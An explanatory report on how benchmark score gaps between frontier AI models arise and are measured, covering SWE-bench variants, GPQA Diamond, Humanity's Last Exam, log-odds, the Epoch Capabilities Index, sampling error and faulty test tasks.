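# Benchmark gaps between frontier AI models and the public state of the art: how they have arisen since GPT-4

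## Which tests and which gaps are meant?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers and outside evaluators use to compare AI models. Each new frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability of its time, comes out with a list of benchmark scores. The public state of the art is the best score of any model that outsiders can use. Some of the new model's scores beat it by a wide margin, and others by a point or less.

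In April 2026, one model showed both a large gap and a small one, depending on the test. The US company Anthropic had built and tested Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, Anthropic compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best public model. On SWE-bench Pro, a software repair test with 731 tasks, Mythos Preview solved 77.8% and Opus 4.6 solved 53.4%, a difference of about 24 points, or roughly 178 tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with 198 questions, the scores were 94.5% and 91.3%, a difference of about 3 points, or roughly six questions.

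### SWE-bench and its two successors

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* test from GitHub, where programmers keep and discuss shared code. A user who finds a bug can report it there as an "issue". A contributor may then propose a fix in a "pull request", often with new tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 2,294 that resolved an issue, changed the test files and turned at least one test from fail to pass.

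For each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix, which averages about 438,000 lines in 3,000 files. It has to write a patch, which is a list of the lines to change. The human fix averages 33 lines. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not been shown. Tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and tests that already passed must still pass. If any test in either group fails, the task counts as unsolved. The score is the percentage of tasks solved, and the best model of 2023, Claude 2, reached 1.96%.

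One task concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The issue reports that the function kernS, which turns text into a formula, crashes on (2*x)/(x-1) because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. The hidden test checks that kernS returns the right formula for the same input.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this task as a good one, but many others were flawed. Some issues omitted requirements that the tests checked, and some tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, and three of them rated each task. Tasks were removed if even one rater raised a serious objection, which eliminated 68.3% of them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

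The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are mostly small. Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025) notes that the screeners expected an experienced engineer to finish about 90% of them in under an hour, and that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of the original projects reviewed patches that the grader had passed, and they would have rejected many of them. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its explanation, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), cites faulty tests and contamination (the presence of a benchmark's questions or solutions in a model's training data).

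*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) keeps the scheme of issue, patch and hidden tests but uses larger repairs. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects in several programming languages. Every fix changes at least 10 lines, and the average fix changes 107 lines across four files. Because larger tasks leave more room for misunderstanding, the model also gets a written list of requirements and the names of the functions that the tests will call. If the task is to add a feature to a web service, for example, the requirements might list the addresses at which the service must respond and what each one must do.

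The SWE-bench Pro tasks fall into a public set of 731, a set of 858 that the researchers keep private, and a set of 276 from the code of start-ups. The scores that Anthropic and OpenAI publish are for the public set. The start-up tasks are much harder for models; Claude Sonnet 4, for example, solved 42.7% of the public tasks and 9.1% of the start-up ones.

### GPQA Diamond

For GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), Rein and colleagues had specialists write 448 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, designed so that a web search would not reveal the answer. The specialists also tried each other's questions to check that, for example, a chemistry question was hard for a physicist. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* mentions this step as one reason the benchmark was laborious and expensive to build. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026),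 experts in the right field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields, who had free use of the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average, scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Diamond is the hardest part, made up of the 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most of the non-experts got wrong. The 65% and 34% scores are for the full set of 448 questions, although Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* and others report them for Diamond. The original expert checkers' results can't provide a fair human score for Diamond, because it includes only questions they answered correctly. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the UK government's open code for running the test, lists an expert baseline of 69.7% beside its Diamond results.

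A sample question from the same page is which of four energy differences would let an observer tell apart two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The options are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. By the uncertainty principle, the energy of a state that lasts 10⁻⁹ seconds is uncertain by about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, so only 10⁻⁴ is large enough.

Today's models outscore the experts. *GPQA Diamond*, from the outside evaluator Vals AI, shows a best score of 95.45% as of September 2026. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models and regards it as saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the attainable maximum for the test to distinguish them.

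### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam was created in response to the saturation of earlier benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium describe the exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). It has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, biology and medicine 11%, computer science 10% and physics 9%. The rest cover subjects from chemistry to classics. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice. The others need a short exact answer, which a language model compares with the official one.

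One published example is a question about a small oval bone in hummingbirds, embedded in the tissue where a tail muscle attaches. The answer is the number of paired tendons the bone supports.

The organisers tried each question proposed for the exam on several leading models and rejected it if the models got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models answered incorrectly, and human reviewers then narrowed those down further. The low initial scores, such as 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, therefore resulted partly from this selection, as the organisers point out.

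Developers report scores on the exam with and without tools, usually web search and the ability to run code. In Anthropic's April figures, tools raised Mythos Preview's score from 56.8% to 64.7% and Opus 4.6's from 40.0% to 53.1%. The weaker model gained more, so the gap narrowed from 16.8 points to 11.6. By November 2026, the best score with tools in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* was 74.2%, achieved by the model of the same name.

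### How a score comes about

A benchmark score depends on both the model and how it was run. A language model only produces text, so to repair software it needs a harness, often called a scaffold, which is the software around the model during a test. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, describes a fairly simple harness in *SWE-bench Verified*. A prompt explains the issue and tells the model not to alter the tests. The model can run commands and edit files, and it sees the result of each action before choosing the next. A cap on the total amount of text keeps it from running indefinitely. The model has no internet connection, and Epoch deletes the project's later history so that the model can't look up the human fix.

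Better harnesses give better scores. Brand and Denain cite Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom harness. The effect was larger in the early days. OpenAI found that published results for GPT-4 on an easier selection of SWE-bench tasks ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the harness. Even multiple-choice scores can depend slightly on the harness. Epoch's grader for GPQA Diamond looks for the answer in a fixed format, and a few older models scored around 15%, worse than guessing, because they did not follow it.

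Scores can also depend on reasoning effort. A reasoning model is trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, and the person running the test can usually choose how long it thinks. *Behold Mythos!*, an account of Anthropic's June 2026 models, lists five effort settings from low to max. On Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers found that accuracy rose steadily with each doubling of the text a model wrote, up to about 16,000 tokens (pieces of words), then fell. The effect of effort can be large or small. GPT-5 solved 15.7% of the commercial SWE-bench Pro tasks at high effort and 14.9% at medium. But in a December 2025 run of GPQA Diamond by Inspect Evals, GPT-5.1 finished in two minutes and scored 65.2%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 70 minutes and scored 92.9%. Running time also depends on the provider's servers, but much of the difference in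 time was probably due to effort. Developers tend to report results at the highest effort settings, as Anthropic did when it ran Mythos Preview at max.

The number of attempts also matters. Models vary from run to run, and Mythos Preview scored between 56.4% and 61.4% on a version of SWE-bench with screenshots. Anthropic therefore averaged five runs for its headline figures, which makes them steadier but not higher. A harness that writes several solutions and submits the most promising one raises the score, but it costs more to run and the result is no longer comparable with a score from single attempts.

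Most scores that make news come from the developers. In the April comparison, Anthropic ran its own models and copied rivals' scores from their publications or public leaderboards, so the scores in one row may come from different harnesses. Anthropic warned that this made the comparison inexact for one coding test, Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Outside evaluators remove part of the problem by testing all models the same way. Epoch AI uses the same prompts for every model, runs most of them 16 times on GPQA Diamond and publishes the margin of error. Its results do not always match the developers'. For the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch measured 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributed the difference to settings but could not say which ones. This 10-point difference for a single model is three times the gap between Mythos Preview and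 Opus 4.6 on that test. It seems to have been unusual, though, as most scores agreed closely when Epoch compared developers' GPQA Diamond results with its own more widely. Epoch cannot run models it has no access to, so for a model that stays inside a company, the developer's own number may be the only one.

### Four gaps

People use "gap" for at least four distances between scores. SWE-bench Pro supplies an example of each.

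| Gap | What it compares | Example on SWE-bench Pro | Size in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | A new model with its developer's previous one, or with the previous record | Claude Mythos Preview 77.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 53.4% (April 2026) | 24.4 | Anthropic |
| Lead | The best model with its best rival at the same date | Among public models, GPT-5.4 57.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 54.2% (April 2026) | 3.5 | Anthropic |
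| Distance from a held-back model to the public state of the art | A model that its developer has not made generally available with the best one that outsiders can use | Claude Mythos Preview 77.8%, GPT-5.4 57.7% (April 2026) | 20.1 | Anthropic |
| Lag of open-weight models | The best model whose trained parameters anyone can download with the best model overall | Kimi K2 27.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 43.6% (2025) | 15.9 | Deng and colleagues |

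These are easy to confuse. The 24 points at the head of this section are a jump, and they overstate Mythos Preview's lead over the best public model on that test, which was OpenAI's and not Anthropic's. The confusion is more misleading on GPQA Diamond. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already scored 94.3%, so a jump of 3 points took Anthropic just 0.2 points past the public state of the art.

Even the word "jump" is ambiguous, because an announcement can correctly measure a new model's gain against different models. With tools, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 8.6 points more on Humanity's Last Exam than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, but only 6.5 points more than Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the other models in Anthropic's comparison.

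The gap between a withheld model and publicly available ones depends on business decisions as much as on technology. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and Claude Fable 5, which has the same base model but additional safeguards, to everyone. R&D World (2026) lists Mythos 5 at 80.3% and Fable 5 at 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro. The gap had fallen from 20 points in April to less than one point in June, mainly because Anthropic had begun selling a model of the same class.

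The open-weight example rests on better measurement than the other three, because Deng and colleagues ran both models themselves in the same harness. But they describe Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as an earlier-generation model, so some of the 16 points may reflect when each developer finished its model rather than whether the model can be downloaded.

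## How can the size of a gap be measured?

Announcements and the table above give gaps in percentage points. A gap can also be measured as the share of the weaker model's failures that the stronger model removes, the difference in log-odds between the two scores, or the time AI progress usually takes to get from the lower score to the higher one. The choice of unit matters because it changes how the gaps rank by size.

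### Points, failures and odds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives four pairs of scores that can be used to compare the units. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.4% and Mythos Preview scored 77.8%, a gap of 24.4 points. Opus 4.6 failed 46.6% of the tasks and Mythos Preview failed 22.2%, so the newer model's failure rate was 52% lower (24.4/46.6).

The odds of success are the share solved divided by the share failed. They are 1.15 for Opus 4.6 and 3.50 for Mythos Preview, about three times as high. The log-odds gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two odds, which is 1.12 here. Successive log-odds gaps can be added, so if one model triples a baseline model's odds and its successor triples them again, the successor's gap over the baseline is twice the first model's.

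The same arithmetic for all four tests gives the following.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Gap in points | Failures removed | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | 24.4 | 52% | 1.12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 40.0% | 56.8% | 16.8 | 28% | 0.68 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | 13.1 | 68% | 1.30 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.3% | 94.5% | 3.2 | 37% | 0.49 |

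Measured in points, the gap is by far the largest on SWE-bench Pro, followed by Humanity's Last Exam and then SWE-bench Verified. By the other two measures, the gap is largest on SWE-bench Verified. Humanity's Last Exam ranks last in failures removed, behind even GPQA Diamond.

The share of failures removed suits people who have to fix what a model gets wrong. Out of 1,000 repairs like those in SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6 would leave 192 for a human and Mythos Preview would leave 61. But this measure barely registers progress on a very hard test. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench in 2023, and a model that solved five times as many tasks would have removed only 8% of the failures. Log-odds treat successes and failures alike, so a rise from 2% to 10% counts the same as a rise from 90% to 98%.

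When a model scores near the top of a test, a few faulty tasks can greatly change both the log-odds gap and the share of failures removed. Suppose that 25 of the 500 Verified tasks were impossible because their tests rejected every correct fix. On the other 475, Opus 4.6 would have solved 85.1% and Mythos Preview 98.8%. The gap in points would barely change, from 13.1 to 13.8, but the log-odds gap would about double, from 1.30 to 2.7, and the share of failures removed would rise from 68% to 92%. The effect is this large because Mythos Preview failed only about 30 tasks, so the 25 impossible ones would account for most of its failures. They would matter little if both models had failed hundreds of tasks.

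### Why gaps are widest in the middle of a test

The case for log-odds comes from item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a simple version of it to AI models. Each AI model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

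score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S. When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. A much weaker model scores close to 0% and a much stronger one close to 100%. Rearranged, the formula reads

log-odds of the score = α(C − D)

For two AI models on the same benchmark, the benchmark's difficulty D cancels out, so the log-odds gap is α times the difference in capability.

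The gap in points also depends on how high the scores are. For a small improvement, the rise in score is close to α × p × (1 − p) times the rise in capability, where p is the score as a fraction. The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and less than 0.05 at 95%, so the same small improvement adds about five times as many points at 50% as at 95%. This happens because a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty and, on this account, most are close to the benchmark's average difficulty. A model near that level gains many tasks from a small improvement, while a model well above it has only a few hard ones left to gain.

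Applying Mythos Preview's 1.12 log-odds improvement on SWE-bench Pro to models with different starting scores shows how strong the effect is.

| Score before | Score after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.9% | 8.9 |
| 20% | 43.3% | 23.3 |
| 36.4% | 63.6% | 27.2 |
| 53.4% (Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro) | 77.8% | 24.4 |
| 80.8% (Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified) | 92.8% | 12.0 |
| 91.3% (Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond) | 97.0% | 5.7 |
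| 98% | 99.3% | 1.3 |

The gain peaks at 27 points, when the benchmark's difficulty is exactly halfway between the old model and the new one. In April 2026, SWE-bench Pro was close to that midpoint and GPQA Diamond was far below it. If Mythos Preview had improved by the same log-odds on GPQA Diamond as on SWE-bench Pro, it would have gained 5.7 points there instead of 3.2. Opus 4.6's starting score on each test therefore accounts for almost 19 of the 21 points by which the gain on SWE-bench Pro exceeded the gain on GPQA Diamond.

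Log-odds remove the effect of a benchmark's difficulty but not of its slope, which reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. Scores rise steeply when the tasks are about equally hard, because a small improvement lets a model solve most of them, and slowly when the tasks range from easy to very hard. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles). Their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. An improvement from 140 to 150 on Epoch's capability scale raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

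Those two slopes differ by a factor of 2.6. The largest log-odds gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, on SWE-bench Verified, is also 2.6 times the smallest, on GPQA Diamond. Ordinary differences in slope could therefore produce the whole spread in gaps, even if Mythos Preview were the same distance ahead in every field. This is not proof, because Epoch's examples are not the slopes of these four tests.

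### Which gaps exceed the sampling error?

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those it could have included, and a different sample would have given slightly different scores. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the standard error is 2.0 points for Opus 4.6 and 1.6 points for Mythos Preview. The standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here 2.6 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 5.0 points.

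On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the standard errors are 1.8 points for Opus 4.6 and 1.5 for Mythos Preview, so the margin for the difference is 4.7 points. This is hardly smaller than the margin for GPQA Diamond, although SWE-bench Pro has almost four times as many tasks. The margin remains large because p(1 − p), which determines the noise, is highest for scores in the middle of the range, where scores are also the most sensitive.

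| Test | Questions | Gap in points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 24.4 | ±4.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 2,500 | 16.8 | ±2.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 13.1 | ±4.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.2 | ±5.0 |

Three of the gaps are at least three times their margin of error, so chance in the selection of questions can't explain them. The gap on GPQA Diamond is within its margin of error.

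These margins are somewhat too wide. Anthropic averaged several runs, which removes part of the noise, though it adds no new questions. Both models also answered the same questions, so a batch that happened to be easy would have helped both. A more sensitive test counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The GPQA Diamond gap amounts to about six questions. If Mythos Preview got six questions right that Opus 4.6 had missed, and missed none that Opus 4.6 had got right, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time. If it gained seven questions and lost one, the figure would be 7%, and if it gained ten and lost four, 18%. Even on this test, the gap is convincing only if Mythos Preview also got right every question that Opus 4.6 did.

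Some smaller gaps are within the margin of error. Mythos Preview and Gemini 3.1 Pro differ by 0.2 points on GPQA Diamond, which is less than half a question. GPT-5.4 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.5 points on SWE-bench Pro, where the margin for that pair is about 5 points.

### One scale for many tests

A single benchmark can compare only models that are fairly close in ability. In an Epoch AI dataset covering three mathematics tests, the small open-weight model Llama 2-7B scored 17% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and GPT-4 scored 92%, which leaves little room to measure anything better than GPT-4. On a mock version of the AIME, a US mathematics contest, GPT-4 scored 1% and GPT-5 scored 87%. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. None of these tests can compare all three models, but two tests can be linked through a model that took both. For example, GPT-4's scores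 on GSM8K and the mock AIME show how much harder the contest is than the word problems.

Ho and colleagues, of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, joined up such chains on a large scale. They took 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three scores or fewer. Starting with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, a computer adjusted these values to minimize the squared differences between the logistic formula's predictions and the actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The researchers did not include release dates or computing power, so nothing in the method forces newer or larger models to rank higher.

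The scores do not determine the scale's zero or unit, so researchers have to choose both, as with temperature. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because the formula depends on these values only through C − D. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81, and GPT-5 at high effort 2.65.

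The public version of this scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI stretches and shifts the raw numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

With the raw values from 2025, 0.84 units correspond to 20 points, so one raw unit equals about 24 points. This conversion gives GPT-4 a score of 125, close to the 126.2 in Epoch's data of September 2026. The index has no maximum, and because the values 130 and 150 are arbitrary, only differences between scores are meaningful.

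The logistic curve starts at 0%, but someone who guesses on a four-choice test gets 25%. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, Epoch rescales such scores before the fit so that guessing counts as zero, which amounts to (score − 25%) / 75%. A raw score of 40% on GPQA Diamond becomes 20%, and 62.5% becomes 50%. The correction has little effect on the log-odds gap between high scores. For example, 91.3% and 94.5% become 88.4% and 92.7%, and the gap between them moves from 0.49 to 0.51.

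Epoch also corrects scores at the top of the scale for benchmarks with a known share of faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the questions in its three lower tiers, so the best attainable score was 57%, and a raw score of 30% counts as 53%. Epoch uses each model's best result on each benchmark across effort settings and providers, so the index estimates what a model can do at its best, regardless of cost.

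By December 2026 the index covered 264 AI models and 59 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. It does not include SWE-bench Pro, which has the largest of the four gaps in points, so scores on that benchmark don't directly affect any model's ECI.

### How exact is an ECI score?

Epoch now uses Bayesian statistics to fit the formula, which gives a distribution of plausible values for each model's capability instead of a single best value. The published ECI is the mean of that distribution, and the 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The method lets the amount of noise differ between benchmarks, and treats it as greatest for scores around 50% and smaller towards 0% and 100%. A model qualifies only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 10% and 90%, the range in which scores are informative.

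Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they define the scale, and Epoch AI expresses all uncertainty relative to them. Their capabilities are still not known exactly. Intervals tend to widen with distance from these two anchors. Epoch AI got the intervals in its September 2026 data from repeated fits to resampled data. In that data, GPT-5.1 scores 149.6, with an interval of 148.6 to 150.8. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with an interval almost three times as wide, from 159.3 to 165.8. The early open-weight model LLaMA-7B scores 96.0, with an interval of 85.6 to 103.4.

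The uncertainty is wide for the strongest models, where people most want to measure gaps, partly because hard tests are scarce. Anthropic computes its own variant of the index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Even in that collection, most benchmarks were easier than Mythos Preview's level, so few could measure its score precisely. Anthropic also refitted its index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, to see how much the result changed. Its staff were most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

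If almost every model scores near zero on a new, hard test, the data contain only the flat start of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of such tests. Another weakness is that the fit uses one average score per benchmark. If a benchmark's makers split it into two halves and published both, the same questions would count twice as much.

Uncertainty intervals don't account for error from treating capability as one number. That assumption holds up fairly well, since the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But some of the errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test with images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

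Such specialisation can reverse a lead. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 points on the general index (166 to 164) but trails it by 3 points on the index's software benchmarks (164 to 167). The software score is more relevant to someone choosing a model for programming.

### From points to months

Dividing a gap in scores by the yearly rise in the best score gives the gap in years. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a one-point gap equals about 26 days.

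Epoch's September data omit Mythos Preview but include Claude Fable 5, the public model of the same class, released in June 2026. Fable 5 scores 7.5 points above Opus 4.6. At 14 points a year, that is a little over six months of progress, though the two models were released only about four months apart. Fable 5 was only 0.8 points, or about three weeks, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, the best model from another developer at that date. One release can therefore represent half a year's progress for its developer but only three weeks' progress for the public state of the art.

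Both figures are rough. If the two models' errors are independent, the 7.5-point jump has a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, so it corresponds to anywhere from three to nine and a half months. The lead over GPT-5.5 Pro has a margin of error of more than 4 points, so the data do not show which of the two models is better.

A gap's size in months also depends on the trend used to convert points into time. Epoch measured a gain of 6 points a year for models without trained reasoning, and at that rate the same 7.5 points would take 15 months. A lead in 2023 and a lead in 2026 can be equal in points but very different in months.

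Converting a gap on a single benchmark to months requires first dividing the log-odds gap by the benchmark's slope to get ECI points. If the slope were as shallow as WeirdML's, the 1.12 log-odds that Mythos Preview gained on SWE-bench Pro would be 14 ECI points, or a year of progress. The same gain would be 5.3 points, or four and a half months, if the slope were as steep as ARC-AGI's.

If capability were a single number, all four tests in the worked example would show the same gap in months, because the gap would depend only on the two models being compared. There would then be no ranking. Real models are better at some tasks than others, so the gap varies from test to test, and the index averages the results.

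The average and a single test can disagree about which of two gaps is larger. In the dataset with the three mathematics tests, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 47% on the mock AIME at high effort, o3-mini scored 77% and GPT-5 scored 91%. The step from o1-mini to o3-mini was 30 points, and the step from o3-mini to GPT-5 was 14. On the ECI, the first step was smaller, at 3.7 points against 9.1, or about three months against eight. GPT-5 was close to the maximum score on the mock AIME, which explains part of the reversal. But the first step is still larger in log-odds, at 1.33 against 1.11, so o3-mini was probably better at contest mathematics than at the rest of what the index covers.

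A gap in months still describes only benchmark performance, and two attempts to relate it to real work point in different directions. METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

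### Scores from different dates do not mix

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so a new result can change old scores. If a new model does well on a benchmark where all the others did badly, the benchmark's estimated difficulty changes, and so does the estimated capability of every model that took it. Epoch AI warns that a model's score may shift slightly even when nobody has retested it. New results for the model itself, new benchmarks and changes of method can shift it more.

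The shifts differ between models. GPT-4 scored 125.7 in Epoch's 147-model dataset with the three mathematics tests and 126.2 in its September 2026 data. The score of the first version of Kimi K2 rose from 134.9 to 140.6 between the same datasets. The difference between the two models' scores grew from 9 points to 14, though neither model had changed.

A difference between ECI scores is meaningful only if both scores come from the same snapshot. Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, a lead of 2 points, or less than two months. But GPT-6 Astra appears at 169 in Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026, and comparing that score with Lee's 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 would give a lead of 5 points, or more than four months.

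## How much of a gap can come from the test and not the model?

A test can distort scores by marking correct answers wrong, for example, or by using questions that a model saw during training. Some faults change every model's score by a similar amount, which makes the scores misleading but leaves the gaps between models mostly unchanged. Others affect one model more than another, which can create, widen or hide a gap.

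Suppose a fifth of a test's tasks are impossible. A model that solves 90% of the other tasks scores 72%, and one that solves 60% scores 48%, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 24. But if the better model has memorised the expected answers to the impossible tasks, it scores 92% and the gap grows to 44 points.

### Tasks that reject correct answers

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified had been screened for faults, but OpenAI found many more faulty ones when it audited the benchmark in February 2026. It selected 138 tasks that o3, its 2025 reasoning model, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. Flaws in the tests or the description made 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) extremely difficult or impossible, even for the best programmer.

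That percentage applies only to the audited tasks, which were more likely than average to be faulty because OpenAI selected tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The 362 unaudited tasks may also have flaws, but o3 solved them consistently, so their tests accept at least some solutions.

In 49 of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required a detail that the description didn't specify. One task is to fix a tool that draws diagrams of Python code but ignores the data types programmers write beside their variables. The human fix added a function named get_annotation, and the tests load it by that name. The name isn't in the description, so a working fix that uses a different one fails.

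In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide, meaning they checked for things the description did not specify. One of these tasks comes from a pull request that fixed three separate bugs in a SymPy function. The task describes only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three, so models in OpenAI's runs often fixed the described bug and still failed the task. The remaining seven tasks had other flaws.

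If all 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have solved at least 50 of them. A model can pass a narrow test by happening to choose the expected name, or by remembering it. The published totals do not show how many of the 82 Claude Opus 4.6 solved. Flawed tasks could therefore account for anywhere from none to all of the 13-point gap between the two models.

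Humanity's Last Exam has a similar problem, because some of its official answers are wrong. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the chemistry and biology answers and judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading in light of the published literature (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). The exam's organisers give lower figures in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), where they estimate that experts dispute 15.4% of the answers overall and 18% in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. A model that lost every disputed question could score at most about 85%, which would put Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2% closer to the maximum than it looks.

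*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and its answer, several AI models made eight attempts at it, and the researchers' own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the explanation accompanying an answer, which doesn't affect scores. Judging by how much the scores moved, the researchers changed the question or the official answer for about a quarter of the text-only questions.

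One of the wrong answers concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one AI model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model accepts a piece if both are the same model. The official answer was that it sometimes rejects one, because of tiny numerical differences between two ways of running the calculation on a chip. The corrected answer is that it accepts every piece, as it would in theory.

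| Model | Original score | Corrected score | Points behind Gemini 3 Pro, original | Points behind Gemini 3 Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 15.5 | 11.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 20.5 | 19.2 |

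The corrections raised these scores by about 8 to 12 points and left the models in the same order. The errors had therefore mostly lowered the scores overall, but they also affected the gaps. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro shrank by almost a third after the corrections. On the changed questions alone, Gemini 3 Pro had led GPT-5.2 by 19.0% to 14.4%, but after the corrections GPT-5.2 led by 52.5% to 48.9%. The corrections may favour AI models somewhat, since the researchers used models' answers as evidence when looking for errors.

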